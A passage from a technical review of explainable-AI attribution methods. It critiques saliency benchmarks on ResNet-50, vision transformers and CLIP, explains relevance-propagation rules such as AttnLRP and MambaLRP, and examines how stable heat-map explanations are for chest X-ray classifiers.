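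| Grad-CAM | 5.4 / 6.6 | 3.5 / 5.1 | 4.8 / 4.6 |
| Occlusion | 5.2 / 5.7 | 5.4 / 5.4 | 4.4 / 5.2 |
| IG+SmoothGrad | 6.2 / 5.7 | 6.1 / 4.4 | 6.4 / 6.1 |
| Gradient map | 4.9 / 5.8 | 5.8 / 6.6 | 5.5 / 5.9 |

According to the supplement, IG+SmoothGrad ranks first on ViT-Base and Grad-CAM ranks first on CLIP. ResNet-50 hardly has a winner, since nine of the eleven methods have average ranks between 5.7 and 6.1, about what random ordering would give. The results still support the general claim that ranks depend on the network. Grad-CAM is last on ResNet-50, second on ViT-Base and first on CLIP, and SmoothGrad is last on CLIP by a wide margin. But the evidence for the three named winners is too weak to base a choice on.

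### Checking the selection guide

For ResNet-50 on natural images, Kowsar and colleagues recommend SmoothGrad for faithfulness and label it "rank 1", but that is its overall rank across eleven datasets, ten of them medical. In the main table's ImageNet results, where lower is better, Grad-CAM has 2.67, occlusion 4.00, and SmoothGrad and Guided Backpropagation 4.50 each. In the supplement, Guided Backpropagation is first at 3.83, followed by Grad-CAM at 4.50 and SmoothGrad at 4.83. The three faithfulness scores alone don't support the recommendation either, because Guided Backpropagation averages 3.7 on them and SmoothGrad 4.0. SmoothGrad is first only on infidelity. In a caution in the same guide, Kowsar and colleagues also note that Grad-CAM performs well on ResNet-50 with natural images.

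For CLIP on natural images, the guide lists SmoothGrad as the best method on ImageNet and Grad-CAM as the general choice. In the main table, SmoothGrad is first, at 2.83, but Grad-CAM is eighth. In the supplement, IG-IDGI is first, Grad-CAM is a close third and SmoothGrad is fifth.

The medical recommendations match the main table, but several do not match the supplement. For ResNet-50, the guide recommends Guided Backpropagation for skin images and gradient maps for ultrasound, but in the supplement occlusion leads on both, with an average rank of 3.83. The source of that rank is worth checking before switching to occlusion.

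### Problems with the scores

Occlusion's ranking on ResNet-50 depends heavily on its sensitivity score, which is exactly zero on ImageNet and on seven of the ten medical datasets. Without that score, its average rank on ImageNet worsens from 5.3 to 6.2. The zeros seem more likely to be an artefact of the calculation than a sign of perfect stability, because the score varies widely between similar datasets. On three datasets of CT slices that show the same organs in different planes, it is 0.000, 0.742 and 0.898. Kowsar and colleagues attribute the zeros to occlusion's deterministic sliding window, but a deterministic method only guarantees the same map for the same image, and sensitivity compares maps of slightly different images. Gradient maps are also deterministic, and their sensitivity on ImageNet is 0.477.

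PIC and AIC measure different things, yet their values are identical to three decimals in every row of the supplement, including the standard deviations. The supplement probably lists one of them twice by mistake. These identical values make up a third of every average rank, which favors methods that do well on them. Counting them only once raises Grad-CAM's average rank for ResNet-50 on ImageNet from 4.5 to 5.2, level with SmoothGrad.

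Before computing any score, Kowsar and colleagues rescale each map to run from 0 to 1. This does not affect insertion and deletion, which use only the order of the pixels, but infidelity depends on the sign and size of each value. For the model $f = 2x_1 - x_2$ and noise of variance $\sigma^2$ in each feature, the correct scores $(2, -1)$ have an infidelity of 0, and the wrong scores $(2, 0)$ have an infidelity of $\sigma^2$. Rescaling turns both into $(1, 0)$, so both get an infidelity of $2\sigma^2$. This may partly explain why infidelity hardly separates the methods. For ResNet-50 on ImageNet, eight of the eleven score between 0.080 and 0.086, and methods only 0.001 apart get different ranks. Kowsar and colleagues infer from infidelity's narrow range that methods differ mainly in robustness, but insertion, which also measures faithfulness, ranges from 0.149 to 0.630 on the same images.

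The average also hides conflicts between scores. Grad-CAM's average of 4.5 makes it look slightly better than a typical method, but on ResNet-50 it has the best insertion score (0.630) and the worst deletion score (0.165). Its coarse map reveals a whole object at once, which quickly restores the network's confidence. Methods that highlight scattered pixels do better on deletion, perhaps partly because deleting pixels all over an image produces an off-manifold input.

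The standard MedMNIST v2 medical images are only 28 pixels wide, and Kowsar and colleagues enlarged small images to 224 pixels by interpolation. After an eightfold enlargement, occlusion's window of 10 × 10 pixels covers little more than one original pixel, and enlargement cannot restore lesions too small to appear in the original image. Dermatology and ultrasound are each represented by a single dataset, and the ultrasound test set has only 156 images. On two datasets, one of retinas and one of tissue, ResNet-50 put essentially all test images in one class. PIC and AIC are useless in these cases, according to the supplement, but the average ranks still include them. No radiologist or pathologist marked the relevant regions, so the benchmark cannot be used to check whether a map highlights the disease. The stability of such maps and their usefulness to clinicians are separate questions.

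### Three proposed mechanisms

Kowsar and colleagues attribute SmoothGrad's result on ResNet-50 to shattered gradients. As layers are added to a deep ReLU network, the gradients at nearby inputs become less correlated, until they resemble white noise. Averaging over noisy copies of the image should then recover the signal. But Balduzzi, Frean and colleagues, who introduced the idea in *The Shattered Gradients Problem* (2017), found that skip connections, which ResNet-50 has, greatly reduce the effect. They could not distinguish the gradients of a plain 50-layer network from white noise, but some correlation remained in a 50-layer residual network. Averaging may still help, but SmoothGrad should then be stable, and on ImageNet it has the highest sensitivity of all eleven methods on all three networks.

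The second explanation is that attention mixes information from the whole image in every layer of a transformer. Kowsar and colleagues suggest that this makes the last layer more useful to Grad-CAM than the local patterns of a convolutional network, and that SmoothGrad's added noise destabilises gradients that were already coherent. Their own measurements conflict with the claim about noise. On ViT-Base, SmoothGrad was among the four most stable methods on nine of the ten medical datasets, with a sensitivity of 0.041 or less. It ranked poorly on that model because of its other scores.

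The paper suggests that occlusion does well on CLIP because of CLIP's contrastive objective. CLIP learned to match images with captions, not to separate classes, so its gradients may follow the wrong geometry. Occlusion uses no gradients, so it would avoid this problem. If this explanation is right, methods that use gradients should do badly on CLIP. But Grad-CAM, which weights its grids by gradients, ranks second on CLIP in the main table and first in the supplement, and Integrated Gradients leads on ophthalmology. Occlusion is also the only method in the benchmark that doesn't use gradients, so some other property unique to it could explain its success.

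The methods' ranks differ between the networks, but the networks differ in many ways at once, so the experiment does not test any of the three mechanisms. A test would have to change one thing and keep the rest fixed, for example by adding or removing skip connections, or by training the same transformer in two ways.

The comparison of ViT-Base with CLIP comes closest to such a test. According to the main text, both use the same backbone (the part of the network that turns an image into features), a ViT-B/32 with patches 32 pixels wide, so a difference between them would have to come from training. But the supplement lists different weights for ViT-Base. For ImageNet, the listed model has patches 16 pixels wide, which gives Grad-CAM a grid of 196 cells instead of CLIP's 49. For the medical images, the listed model is MedViT, the name of a hybrid of convolutional and attention layers. The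 scores also suggest that the medical model is not a standard vision transformer. Guided Backpropagation modifies gradients only at ReLUs, which a standard vision transformer does not have, so there it should be identical to a gradient map. The two methods have identical insertion and deletion scores for CLIP on every dataset and for ViT-Base on ImageNet, but their scores differ for ViT-Base on the medical datasets.

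It is also unclear what the CLIP attributions explain. Kowsar and colleagues removed the text encoder, and an image encoder alone outputs a vector, not a score for each class. They do not specify how they turned this vector into class scores.

### How the training objective changes an attribution

That last step from features to class scores can matter a great deal. In *How to Probe*, Gairola, Böhle and colleagues (2025) kept the backbone frozen and changed only the loss used to train the classification layer on top. The two networks in each comparison therefore extract the same features from every image, so the experiment isolates the effect of that step much better than comparing ViT-Base with CLIP does.

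The usual loss, cross-entropy, uses the softmax function to turn class scores into probabilities. If the backbone outputs the features $a$ and class $c$ has the weights $w_c$, its score is $w_c^\top a$ and its probability is

$$p_c = \frac{\exp(w_c^\top a)}{\sum_k \exp(w_k^\top a)}.$$

Adding the same vector $\Delta w$ to the weights of every class multiplies the numerator and every term of the denominator by $\exp(\Delta w^\top a)$, which cancels. The probabilities and the loss stay the same for every image, so training does not select one set of weights over the other. But the score of class $c$ becomes $w_c^\top a + \Delta w^\top a$, and an attribution of that score includes the pixels that affect the second term, even though this term changes every class's score equally.

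Gairola and colleagues built two such equivalent layers and compared the maps that relevance propagation produced for them. To measure localisation, they arranged images of different classes in a grid and calculated the share of positive attribution that fell on the image of the class being explained. The share was 65.7% for one layer and 11.9% for the other, although their predictions were identical. The class scores before the softmax differ, so this result is consistent with the axiom that networks computing the same function should receive the same attributions. Explaining the difference between the scores of two classes would remove the ambiguity, because $\Delta w$ cancels.

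They then trained layers with binary cross-entropy, which treats each class as a separate yes-or-no question. A shift that raises the scores of wrong classes now increases the loss, so training favours features specific to the class. The maps were better localised, more compact and more stable on a test that deletes pixels. The improvement held for several attribution methods and for both convolutional and transformer backbones, whether trained on labels, unlabelled images or, like CLIP, captions. The choice of loss for this one layer, which holds less than a tenth of the parameters, mattered much more than how the backbone was trained.

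So the training objective affects attributions even when the architecture is the same. For CLIP, Kowsar and colleagues proposed the backbone's contrastive training as the cause, but the layer or procedure that produces the class scores may matter more, and a user can often change it.

### A larger benchmark with different answers

Klein, Lüth and colleagues (2024) had already run a much larger comparison, LATEC, in *Navigating the Maze of Explainable AI*. It covers 17 methods and 20 scores on images, three-dimensional scans and point clouds (sets of points in space that describe a shape). Each type of data has three datasets and three networks, two convolutional and one transformer. For images, the networks are ResNet-50, EfficientNet-b0 and the vision transformer DeiT, and the datasets are ImageNet, retinal scans and satellite photographs. LATEC tests 7,560 combinations in total, but each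 score uses only 50 images per dataset, far fewer than most scores in the Kowsar benchmark.

LATEC has eleven scores for faithfulness, six for robustness and three for complexity (how concentrated a map is). Klein and colleagues keep these groups separate and report how much a method's rank varies within each. The variation is often large. For occlusion, input times gradient and two other methods, the scores within a group agreed significantly better than random ranks in only about 27% of cases.

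Occlusion, for example, ranks third among the 17 methods on images on a faithfulness score that overwrites whole regions, but fifteenth on deletion, which removes pixels in small batches. The region score perturbs the image in almost the same way as occlusion, so it is hardly an independent check. Scores designed to correct one another's flaws may even rank methods in opposite orders. ROAD, which fills deleted pixels with plausible values to avoid off-manifold inputs, correlates negatively with plain deletion. Adding or removing one score can therefore change the winner of a benchmark that uses only a few faithfulness scores. Grad-CAM's conflicting insertion and deletion ranks in the smaller benchmark are another example of disagreement between scores. In both studies, a method's average rank means little without the spread around it.

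The two studies only partly agree on the effect of architecture. Klein and colleagues found that most methods rank similarly across networks and image datasets. This is hard to reconcile with the ResNet-50 results of Kowsar and colleagues, where the top-ranked method changes with almost every medical domain. However, noise could explain much of that change, because the methods' averages are close and the images were small.

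Grad-CAM and its relatives are an exception in LATEC too, but in the opposite direction from the study by Kowsar and colleagues, where Grad-CAM did better on the transformers. On images in LATEC, Grad-CAM ranks third of 14 methods for faithfulness on convolutional networks and ties for first on robustness. On transformers, where three attention-based methods join the comparison, it drops to 9.5 of 17 for faithfulness and 12.5 for robustness. The two studies used slightly different versions of Grad-CAM. Klein and colleagues used absolute activations on transformers in LATEC because the maps would otherwise often have been empty, while Kowsar and colleagues kept only positive values. The studies also used different transformers and scores, so they don't show which result is typical. Anyone using Grad-CAM on a transformer would have to test their particular implementation.

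LATEC does not include CLIP, so it cannot test occlusion's lead there. Its occlusion window is 50 pixels wide, compared with 10 in the Kowsar benchmark, and covers 25 times the area, which makes it nearly a different method. Klein and colleagues added SmoothGrad to other methods but not to the plain gradient map. They found no substantial gain in faithfulness or robustness, whereas in the Kowsar benchmark adding it to Integrated Gradients cut sensitivity from 0.350 to 0.196 for ResNet-50 on ImageNet. LATEC's most consistent method for faithfulness and robustness was Expected Gradients, which averages Integrated Gradients over baselines drawn from the data. Kowsar and colleagues did not test it, so their guide could not have recommended it. Neither study has reference explanations, so the best method in each is only better than the others tested and may still be wrong about the network.

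Relevance propagation is the other exception in LATEC. The rules that Klein and colleagues used on convolutional networks do not preserve the total score on a transformer, so they had to use a cruder rule there. With that rule, the method tied for last in faithfulness on images, and they recommend a version built for attention instead.

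## Relevance propagation for transformers and state-space models

Relevance propagation uses rules written for particular kinds of layer, so each new kind needs its own rule. Klein and colleagues therefore had to use a cruder rule for transformers. Since then, several groups have written rules for transformers and for state-space models, a newer alternative.

### The rules on a simple network

Relevance propagation first assigns the output score $f(x)$ to the output neuron as its relevance. Each neuron then passes its relevance $R_j$ to the neurons that feed it, layer by layer, back to the input features. The conservation rule requires total relevance to stay the same in every layer, so the relevance scores of the input features sum to $f(x)$.

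Conservation does not determine how a neuron divides its relevance. Suppose neuron $j$ computes $z_j = \sum_i a_i w_{ij}$ from the activations $a_i$ of the layer below. The z-rule divides $R_j$ in proportion to the contributions $a_i w_{ij}$. The epsilon rule adds a small constant $\varepsilon$ to the denominator, which keeps the fraction from exploding when positive and negative contributions nearly cancel:

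$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{a_i w_{ij}}{z_j + \varepsilon\,\text{sign}(z_j)}\, R_j$$

The alpha-beta rule divides positive and negative contributions separately. With $[u]^+ = \max(u, 0)$ and $[u]^- = \max(-u, 0)$,

$$R_i = \sum_j \left(\alpha\,\frac{[a_i w_{ij}]^+}{\sum_k [a_k w_{kj}]^+} - \beta\,\frac{[a_i w_{ij}]^-}{\sum_k [a_k w_{kj}]^-}\right) R_j, \qquad \alpha - \beta = 1.$$

For example, suppose two neurons with activations 2 and 1 feed a third through weights 2 and −1, and the third neuron has a relevance of 3. Their contributions are 4 and −1, so $z = 3$.

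| Rule | First neuron | Second neuron |
|---|---|---|
| Epsilon, with $\varepsilon$ near 0 | 4 | −1 |
| Alpha-beta, $\alpha = 1$, $\beta = 0$ | 3 | 0 |
| Alpha-beta, $\alpha = 2$, $\beta = 1$ | 6 | −3 |

Every row sums to 3, so conservation can't be used to choose between them. Sarpong and Commey treat the propagation rule as an assumption the user has to choose, like a baseline.

On a network of linear layers and ReLUs without bias terms (constants added to $z_j$), the epsilon rule reduces to input times gradient as $\varepsilon$ goes to 0. Suppose that in some layer each neuron's relevance is its activation times its gradient, $R_j = a_j\,\partial f/\partial a_j$. This is true of the output neuron, whose gradient is 1. An active ReLU has $a_j = z_j$, which cancels the denominator:

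$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{a_i w_{ij}}{z_j}\, z_j \frac{\partial f}{\partial a_j} = a_i \sum_j w_{ij}\frac{\partial f}{\partial a_j} = a_i\frac{\partial f}{\partial a_i}$$

Inactive ReLUs pass nothing back. The relation therefore holds one layer further down, and so on to the input.

These scores conserve the output because doubling the input of such a network doubles its output. More generally, if multiplying the input by a positive number $c$ multiplies the output by $c^k$, Euler's theorem on homogeneous functions gives

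$$\sum_i x_i \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i} = k\, f(x).$$

Here $k = 1$, so the sum is right. Transformers and state-space models contain layers with other values of $k$.

### What goes wrong in a transformer

A transformer represents each token (a word, a piece of a word or an image patch) as a vector. Layer normalisation subtracts the vector's mean and divides by its standard deviation. The input $(3, 1)$ has mean 2 and standard deviation 1, so the first normalised output is $(3 - 2)/1 = 1$. The input $(30, 10)$ also gives 1. Because the output doesn't depend on the input's scale, $k = 0$ and the input-times-gradient scores sum to zero. With only two inputs, each score is also zero, because the first output is 1 whenever the first input is larger.

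Ali, Schnake and colleagues (2022), in *XAI for Transformers*, calculated how much relevance is preserved in practice. Software adds a small constant to the variance to avoid division by zero, and the fraction preserved is that constant divided by the sum of the variance and the constant. With a variance of 1 and the common constant $10^{-6}$, about a millionth of the relevance is preserved. They proposed treating the standard deviation as fixed while computing the explanation. In the example, the first output then becomes $(x_1 - x_2)/2$, and input times gradient gives 1.5 and −0.5, which sum to 1.

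Softmax attention has a related problem. An attention layer updates each token with a weighted average of value vectors, one computed from each token. To get the weights, it compares the query vector of the token being updated with every token's key vector, and a softmax turns the match scores into positive weights that sum to 1. A token therefore affects the average through both its value and the weights. Input times gradient adds up both effects, and the total can be larger or smaller than the relevance that arrived at the layer. Ali and colleagues showed that the discrepancy depends on the covariance between the match scores and the token vectors, which is rarely zero because the layer computes the scores from those vectors.

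They again held a quantity constant, this time the attention weights. With the weights frozen, attention is a linear layer and the epsilon rule applies. Queries and keys then receive no relevance, so the explanation covers what each token contributed to the layer's output but not why that token received a high weight. In code, both fixes only require blocking gradients through the frozen quantities, after which an ordinary input-times-gradient calculation gives the scores.

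Ali and colleagues tested the repairs with an insertion test that used tokens in place of pixels. The repaired method performed best on all nine datasets of text, molecules and digits. The insertion score rose from 0.847 with input times gradient to 0.908 with the repaired method on movie-review sentences, and from 0.652 to 0.750 on emotional tweets. Most of the gain came from the layer-normalisation repair. On the movie-review sentences, that repair alone reached 0.907, while the attention repair alone reached 0.855. On longer IMDB reviews, the attention repair alone slightly lowered the score, from 0.920 to 0.911.

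### Relevance through the attention weights

Achtibat, Vakilzadeh Hatefi and colleagues (2024), in *AttnLRP*, kept the repair for layer normalisation but objected to freezing the attention weights. Their method, AttnLRP, splits the relevance of each product of a weight and a value equally between the two factors. The weight's half then goes back through the softmax to the queries and keys. If the match scores are $x_i$, the weights $s_i$ and the relevance arriving at each weight $R'_i$, the rule is

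$$R_i = x_i\Big(R'_i - s_i \sum_j R'_j\Big).$$

This rule does not conserve relevance. Achtibat and colleagues defend it by arguing that a softmax over $N$ zeros still outputs $1/N$ for each entry, as if it had a bias, and that a bias should absorb some of the relevance.

They removed tokens from the most relevant down and from the least relevant up, then measured the area between the two resulting curves of the network's output. A larger area is better. For Mixtral, a language model that sends each token through a few of its many "expert" subnetworks, they counted how often the token with the highest relevance score was among the words containing the answer to a question.

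| Method | Vision transformer, ImageNet | Llama 2, IMDB | Llama 2, Wikipedia | Mixtral, answer found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.01 | −0.01 | −0.07 | 0.03 |
| Input times gradient | 0.80 | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.56 |
| Integrated Gradients | 1.54 | 1.23 | 4.05 | 0.68 |
| Attention rollout | 1.31 | −0.64 | −3.49 | 0.05 |
| Gradient-weighted rollout | 2.60 | 1.61 | 9.79 | 0.91 |
| Frozen attention, epsilon rule | 2.53 | 1.72 | 7.85 | 0.50 |
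| Frozen attention, gamma rule | 6.06 | – | – | – |
| AttnLRP | 6.19 | 2.50 | 10.93 | 0.96 |

AttnLRP scores best in every column, but the reasons differ between models. On the vision transformer, nearly all of its advantage comes from the gamma rule, a variant of the epsilon rule that suppresses noise by giving extra weight to positive contributions. The older method, which freezes attention, is almost as good when it uses the same rule. On language models, how the method treats attention matters more, especially on Mixtral, which also uses a softmax to choose experts. On Flan-T5, which has only standard attention layers, the share of answers found rose slightly, from 0.91 to 0.94.

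The rules also assign relevance scores to neurons inside the network, which methods that only perturb the input cannot do in one run. For the prompt "Ice bears live in the", Achtibat and colleagues used the scores to find a neuron in the language model Phi-1.5 that responds to text about cold. When they switched it off and amplified another that responds to text about sweets, the model continued with "sweet, sugary treats of the candy store". This is only one example, but it tests the scores by intervening on the network rather than by inspecting a relevance map.

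### State-space models

The cost of attention grows with the square of the length of the sequence. State-space models avoid this by reading the sequence step by step and keeping a running summary $h_t$:

$$h_t = A_t h_{t-1} + B_t x_t, \qquad y_t = C_t h_t$$

*Mamba* (2023) made state-space models selective by letting the matrices $A_t$, $B_t$ and $C_t$ depend on the current input, so the model can keep some information and drop the rest.

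*MambaLRP* (Rezaei Jafari, Montavon and colleagues, 2024) identifies three places where input times gradient fails to conserve relevance in Mamba. The first is the activation function SiLU, which multiplies its input by a number between 0 and 1 that depends on that input. The second is the matrices of the state-space layers, which also depend on the input. The method treats both the number and the matrices as constants. The third is the gate that multiplies the output of each state-space layer and is computed from the same input. After the first two repairs, both factors in this product scale with the input, so $k = 2$ and the relevance doubles. The method corrects this by treating half of the product as a constant.

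Rezaei Jafari and colleagues tested the method, MambaLRP, by removing features in the two opposite orders, and it had the best score in every comparison. On ImageNet with a vision version of Mamba, it scored 4.72, against 2.68 for the best attention-based method, 1.22 for Integrated Gradients and −0.02 for input times gradient. Without the frozen matrices, its score fell to 0.14. Leaving out the gate repair lowered the score only to 4.02, and leaving out the SiLU repair lowered it only to 4.62. MambaLRP takes about as long to run as input times gradient.

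### Later tests and successors

Arras, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models*, tested the transformer rules on English subject-verb agreement, in which the subject determines whether the verb is singular or plural. They explained the difference between a model's scores for the two verb forms, and counted how often one of the two tokens ranked highest by the explanation belonged to the subject. They compared the rules with other methods, including ALTI-Logit, which treats the attention weights as fixed and does not trace relevance back through the feed-forward layers (the ordinary layers between attention layers).

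| Method | BERT base | GPT-2 small | Llama 3.2 1B |
|---|---|---|---|
| AttnLRP | 78% | 71% | 88% |
| Frozen attention (Ali and colleagues) | 69% | 74% | 69% |
| ALTI-Logit | – | 87% | 69% |
| Gradient map | 78% | 59% | 28% |
| Input times gradient | 29% | 26% | 37% |
| Random scores | 8% | 28% | 24% |

A model could get the verb right from other clues, so the subject is not a perfect reference explanation. Even so, the ranking of the methods changes across three transformers, and the larger versions of GPT-2 and Llama show the same reversal. Arras and colleagues could not explain why. A recommendation for transformers in general is therefore too broad, at least for language.

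*When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) identifies a more basic flaw in AttnLRP, which is that its scores can depend on the order of multiplication. Take $x_1 x_2 x_3$ at $(2, 3, 4)$, with output 24. AttnLRP splits relevance equally at each multiplication, which gives $(6, 6, 12)$ if a program computes $(x_1 x_2)\,x_3$ and $(12, 6, 6)$ if it computes $x_1 (x_2 x_3)$. An equal split among all three factors at once gives 8 each, which is also the Shapley value from a zero baseline. The function is the same every time, so the method violates the axiom that networks computing the same function should receive the same attributions. AttnLRP's scores for two small networks with identical weights and no softmax, differing only in the order of multiplication, had a correlation of 0.79 instead of 1. Standard attention has a softmax between its two multiplications,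 so a programmer cannot regroup them this way, and the problem may be smaller there.

They also compared scores with occlusion, which removes one token at a time from BERT's input. On movie-review sentences, the correlation with occlusion was 0.52 for frozen attention and 0.22 for AttnLRP, but on longer reviews the two were nearly equal, at 0.26 and 0.25. This is weak evidence against AttnLRP because occlusion is a doubtful standard here. When You and colleagues removed tokens cumulatively, as in the tests above, occlusion's ranking scored only 3.14 on the longer reviews, against 6.36 for AttnLRP and 6.75 for frozen attention.

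Bakish, Zimerman and colleagues (2025) pointed out in *Revisiting LRP* that all the earlier rules ignored word order. A transformer treats a sentence as an unordered set of tokens unless it also receives an encoding of each token's position. When the network adds this encoding to the token's vector, part of the relevance belongs to the position, and the older methods discard it. Bakish and colleagues give each position its own score, with separate rules for the different encodings, and report better results than AttnLRP on text and images. Their criticism is sound, because the conservation rule directly implies that the older methods lose this relevance. Their final map is harder to interpret, because it adds up only the positive parts and no longer sums to the output.

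*Playing the Network Backward* (2026) finds that AttnLRP is still the most faithful method for a vision transformer on a test that overwrites pixels in order of relevance. AttnLRP scored 6.43 over the first 20% of pixels (lower is better), followed by the plain gamma rule at 6.64. The paper's own variant of the alpha-beta rule, which freezes attention and concentrates relevance on the strongest connections, localised objects better (0.711 against 0.644), but its pixel score was worse (7.48) and its maps changed more under small changes to the image.

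AttnLRP has had its strongest results on Llama models and Mixtral. On vision transformers it hardly improves on frozen attention with a gamma rule, and on GPT-2 it performs worse than older methods. Much of the favourable evidence comes from the Fraunhofer Heinrich Hertz Institute in Berlin, where most of AttnLRP's developers work, but so does the unfavourable GPT-2 result.

### Attention weights as an explanation

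Many people skip these calculations and look at the attention weights. The network computes them anyway, and a large weight on a word suggests that the word mattered. But in the upper layers each vector already mixes information from many tokens. Attention rollout traces this mixing back to the input by multiplying the weight matrices of successive layers,

$$\tilde A^{(l)} = A^{(l)} \tilde A^{(l-1)},$$

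starting from the identity matrix. If token C gives B a weight of 0.5 in the second layer, and B gave A a weight of 0.8 in the first, this path adds 0.4 to A's score.

Rollout uses only the attention weights. It ignores value vectors, although a token with a weight of 0.9 contributes nothing if its value vector is zero. It also ignores the feed-forward layers, where language models store much of their factual knowledge. The weights are the same whichever output the user asks about, and they are never negative, so they cannot identify evidence against a prediction. Bakish and colleagues recount that Jain and Wallace showed in 2019 that attention weights do not always agree with gradient-based importance or with the model's behaviour. According to You and colleagues, later work clarified when the weights can still be informative.

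Achtibat and colleagues found that rollout did worse than random scores on both Llama tasks. On digit images, Ali and colleagues found that it barely beat random scores (0.358 against 0.324), while the average weights of the last layer alone reached 0.862, so combining the layers made the explanation much worse. Attention weights were more useful when multiplied by the gradient of the chosen output, coming second only to AttnLRP on Wikipedia text and equalling it on Flan-T5. The gradient probably helps because it picks out the attention that affects that output. Raw weights show only which vectors one layer drew its information from.

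### One rule for each architecture

Specialised rules give more faithful explanations on most of these tests, and they require little computation. On the vision transformer in *Playing the Network Backward*, AttnLRP took 0.10 seconds per image, while KernelSHAP took 6.71 seconds. Occluding every word of a long document requires one run of the network per token, while AttnLRP needs roughly one forward and one backward pass. Other researchers have adopted AttnLRP's rules. For instance, *Mitigating Multimodal LLMs Hallucinations via Relevance Propagation at Inference Time* (2026) uses them to reduce hallucinations, and *Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner* (2026) uses them to find which time series influence one another.

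However, each new design needs new rules, and omissions are easy to miss. Transformer rules ignored position for years while scoring best on benchmarks. Comparing the sum of the scores with the output can quickly reveal lost relevance, and both Ali and colleagues and Rezaei Jafari and colleagues made this check. It cannot show that the relevance went to the right features, since all three rows of the two-neuron example pass it.

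*Always Keep Your Promises* (2025) attaches propagation rules to basic operations, such as addition and multiplication, to avoid rewriting the rules for each architecture. Its software works backward through the graph of operations that the automatic-differentiation library records when the network runs. This could save a great deal of work, but the right rule may depend on what an operation does in the network, so a single rule for all multiplications may not work well. In Mamba, for example, Rezaei Jafari and colleagues treated one factor of the product in SiLU as a constant but split relevance equally between the two factors of the gate's product, and found that the equal split worked better for the gate.

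Comparing architectures is harder. If a team applies the epsilon rule to a convolutional network and AttnLRP to a transformer to see whether they rely on the same part of an image, differences between the maps may come from the rules rather than the networks. The choice of rule can have a large effect. On a single vision transformer with frozen attention, replacing the epsilon rule with the gamma rule raised faithfulness from 2.53 to 6.06. Occlusion, Shapley values and Integrated Gradients depend only on the function the network computes and the chosen baseline, so they are safer for such comparisons even where they are less faithful to each network. For auditing many predictions of one Llama model, AttnLRP is the better first choice, and checking it by occluding the few top-scoring tokens takes little compute.

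## Medical images and the stability of explanations

Hospitals that compare X-ray classifiers by their heat maps have the same trouble separating the network's behaviour from that of the attribution method. Elangovan and Ting (2026), in *Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model–Method Pair, Not the Model*, argue that any claim that a network's explanations are stable must name the attribution method, because another method may rank the same networks differently. They still want hospitals to consider stability when choosing a network.

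### Overlap before and after fine-tuning

Elangovan and Ting trained three convolutional networks, already pretrained on ImageNet photographs, to sort chest X-rays into five classes. They trained only the final classification layer for the first ten passes through the X-rays (epochs), then all layers for the next ten (fine-tuning). "Stability" here means the similarity between a network's heat maps of the same image at epochs 8 and 19. This differs from robustness, where the image changes and the network stays the same.

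To measure how much two maps overlapped, they rescaled each map to run from 0 to 1, marked every point above 0.2, and divided the area marked in both maps by the area marked in either. If each map marks 100 points and they share 80, the overlap is 80/120, or 0.67. They used only the 2,430 of 3,354 test images that all three networks classified correctly at both epochs, so no map could have changed because a network had corrected a mistake.

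Both attribution methods are closely related to Grad-CAM. LayerCAM weights each cell of a grid by its own gradient. Grad-CAM++ gives each grid a single weight, as Grad-CAM does, but computes it from a weighted average of the gradients. The table also includes the correlation between the two maps, a second measure of similarity from the same study.

| Network | Accuracy | Overlap, LayerCAM | Overlap, Grad-CAM++ | Correlation, LayerCAM | Correlation, Grad-CAM++ |
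|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet201 | 93.6% | 0.699 | 0.690 | 0.368 | 0.345 |
| InceptionV3 | 97.3% | 0.777 | 0.643 | 0.220 | 0.386 |
| ResNet50V2 | 97.3% | 0.519 | 0.383 | 0.403 | 0.506 |

With both LayerCAM and Grad-CAM++, ResNet50V2 is the least stable network by overlap but the most stable by correlation. The most stable network by overlap is InceptionV3 with LayerCAM and DenseNet201 with Grad-CAM++. The ranking therefore depends on the similarity measure at least as much as on the method. Overlap depends only on the outline of the marked area, and it tends to be higher for maps that cover a lot of the image. Two maps that each mark 90% of an image have an overlap of at least 0.8, wherever their peaks are. This may be why InceptionV3 has both the highest overlap and the lowest correlation with LayerCAM.

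The reversal between DenseNet201 and InceptionV3 is also less general than the averages suggest. The next table gives the overlap for each class, with DenseNet201 first and InceptionV3 second.

| Class | Weight in the average | LayerCAM | Grad-CAM++ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.235 | 0.833 / 0.806 | 0.816 / 0.622 |
| Pneumonia | 0.087 | 0.711 / 0.774 | 0.677 / 0.606 |
| Tuberculosis | 0.528 | 0.617 / 0.775 | 0.615 / 0.688 |
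| COVID-19 | 0.089 | 0.825 / 0.720 | 0.818 / 0.404 |
| Lung opacity | 0.062 | 0.695 / 0.767 | 0.691 / 0.725 |

Pneumonia is the only class for which the choice of method changes which network is more stable. A clinic that mostly sees tuberculosis would find InceptionV3 more stable with either method. Elangovan and Ting weighted the classes by inverse frequency, so tuberculosis supplies more than half of each average although the test set has only 141 such images. They wanted to stop the common classes from dominating, but a plain average of the five class scores would already have done that. With equal class weights, InceptionV3 still leads under LayerCAM (0.768 against 0.736) and trails under Grad-CAM++ (0.609 against 0.723). If every image counts equally, its lead under LayerCAM shrinks from 0.078 to 0.019, an effect Elangovan and Ting class as negligible. InceptionV3's maps also changed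 much more during fine-tuning according to Grad-CAM++ than according to LayerCAM, and this more robust result is enough to support the paper's title.

### Choosing a network for its stable maps

When several networks predict equally well, Elangovan and Ting propose that developers and hospital purchasers prefer the one whose explanation stability depends least on the attribution method, in this case DenseNet201. They also ask regulators to make manufacturers specify the attribution method when they submit a device, and to require new validation if it changes.

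There is a reasonable case for preferring networks with stable explanation maps. Manufacturers retrain their models, and if the maps changed after each update, radiologists would have to relearn how to read them. Maps that change while the diagnosis stays the same also give clinicians a reason to distrust a correct diagnosis. A seller could also choose the method that makes its device look best. On one COVID-19 image, InceptionV3's overlap was 0.949 with LayerCAM and 0.071 with Grad-CAM++. If two networks really are equally accurate, preferring the steadier one has no downside. The request to regulators is even easier to defend, because a hospital cannot interpret a map without knowing how the software made it.

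But these networks are not equally accurate. Elangovan and Ting call them equivalent because each has an AUC above 0.99 (the AUC is the chance that a model scores a random positive case above a random negative one). The networks' accuracies imply about 215 errors for DenseNet201 on the 3,354 test images and about 91 for each of the others. A hospital that followed the recommendation would get steadier heat maps but more than twice as many wrong classifications.

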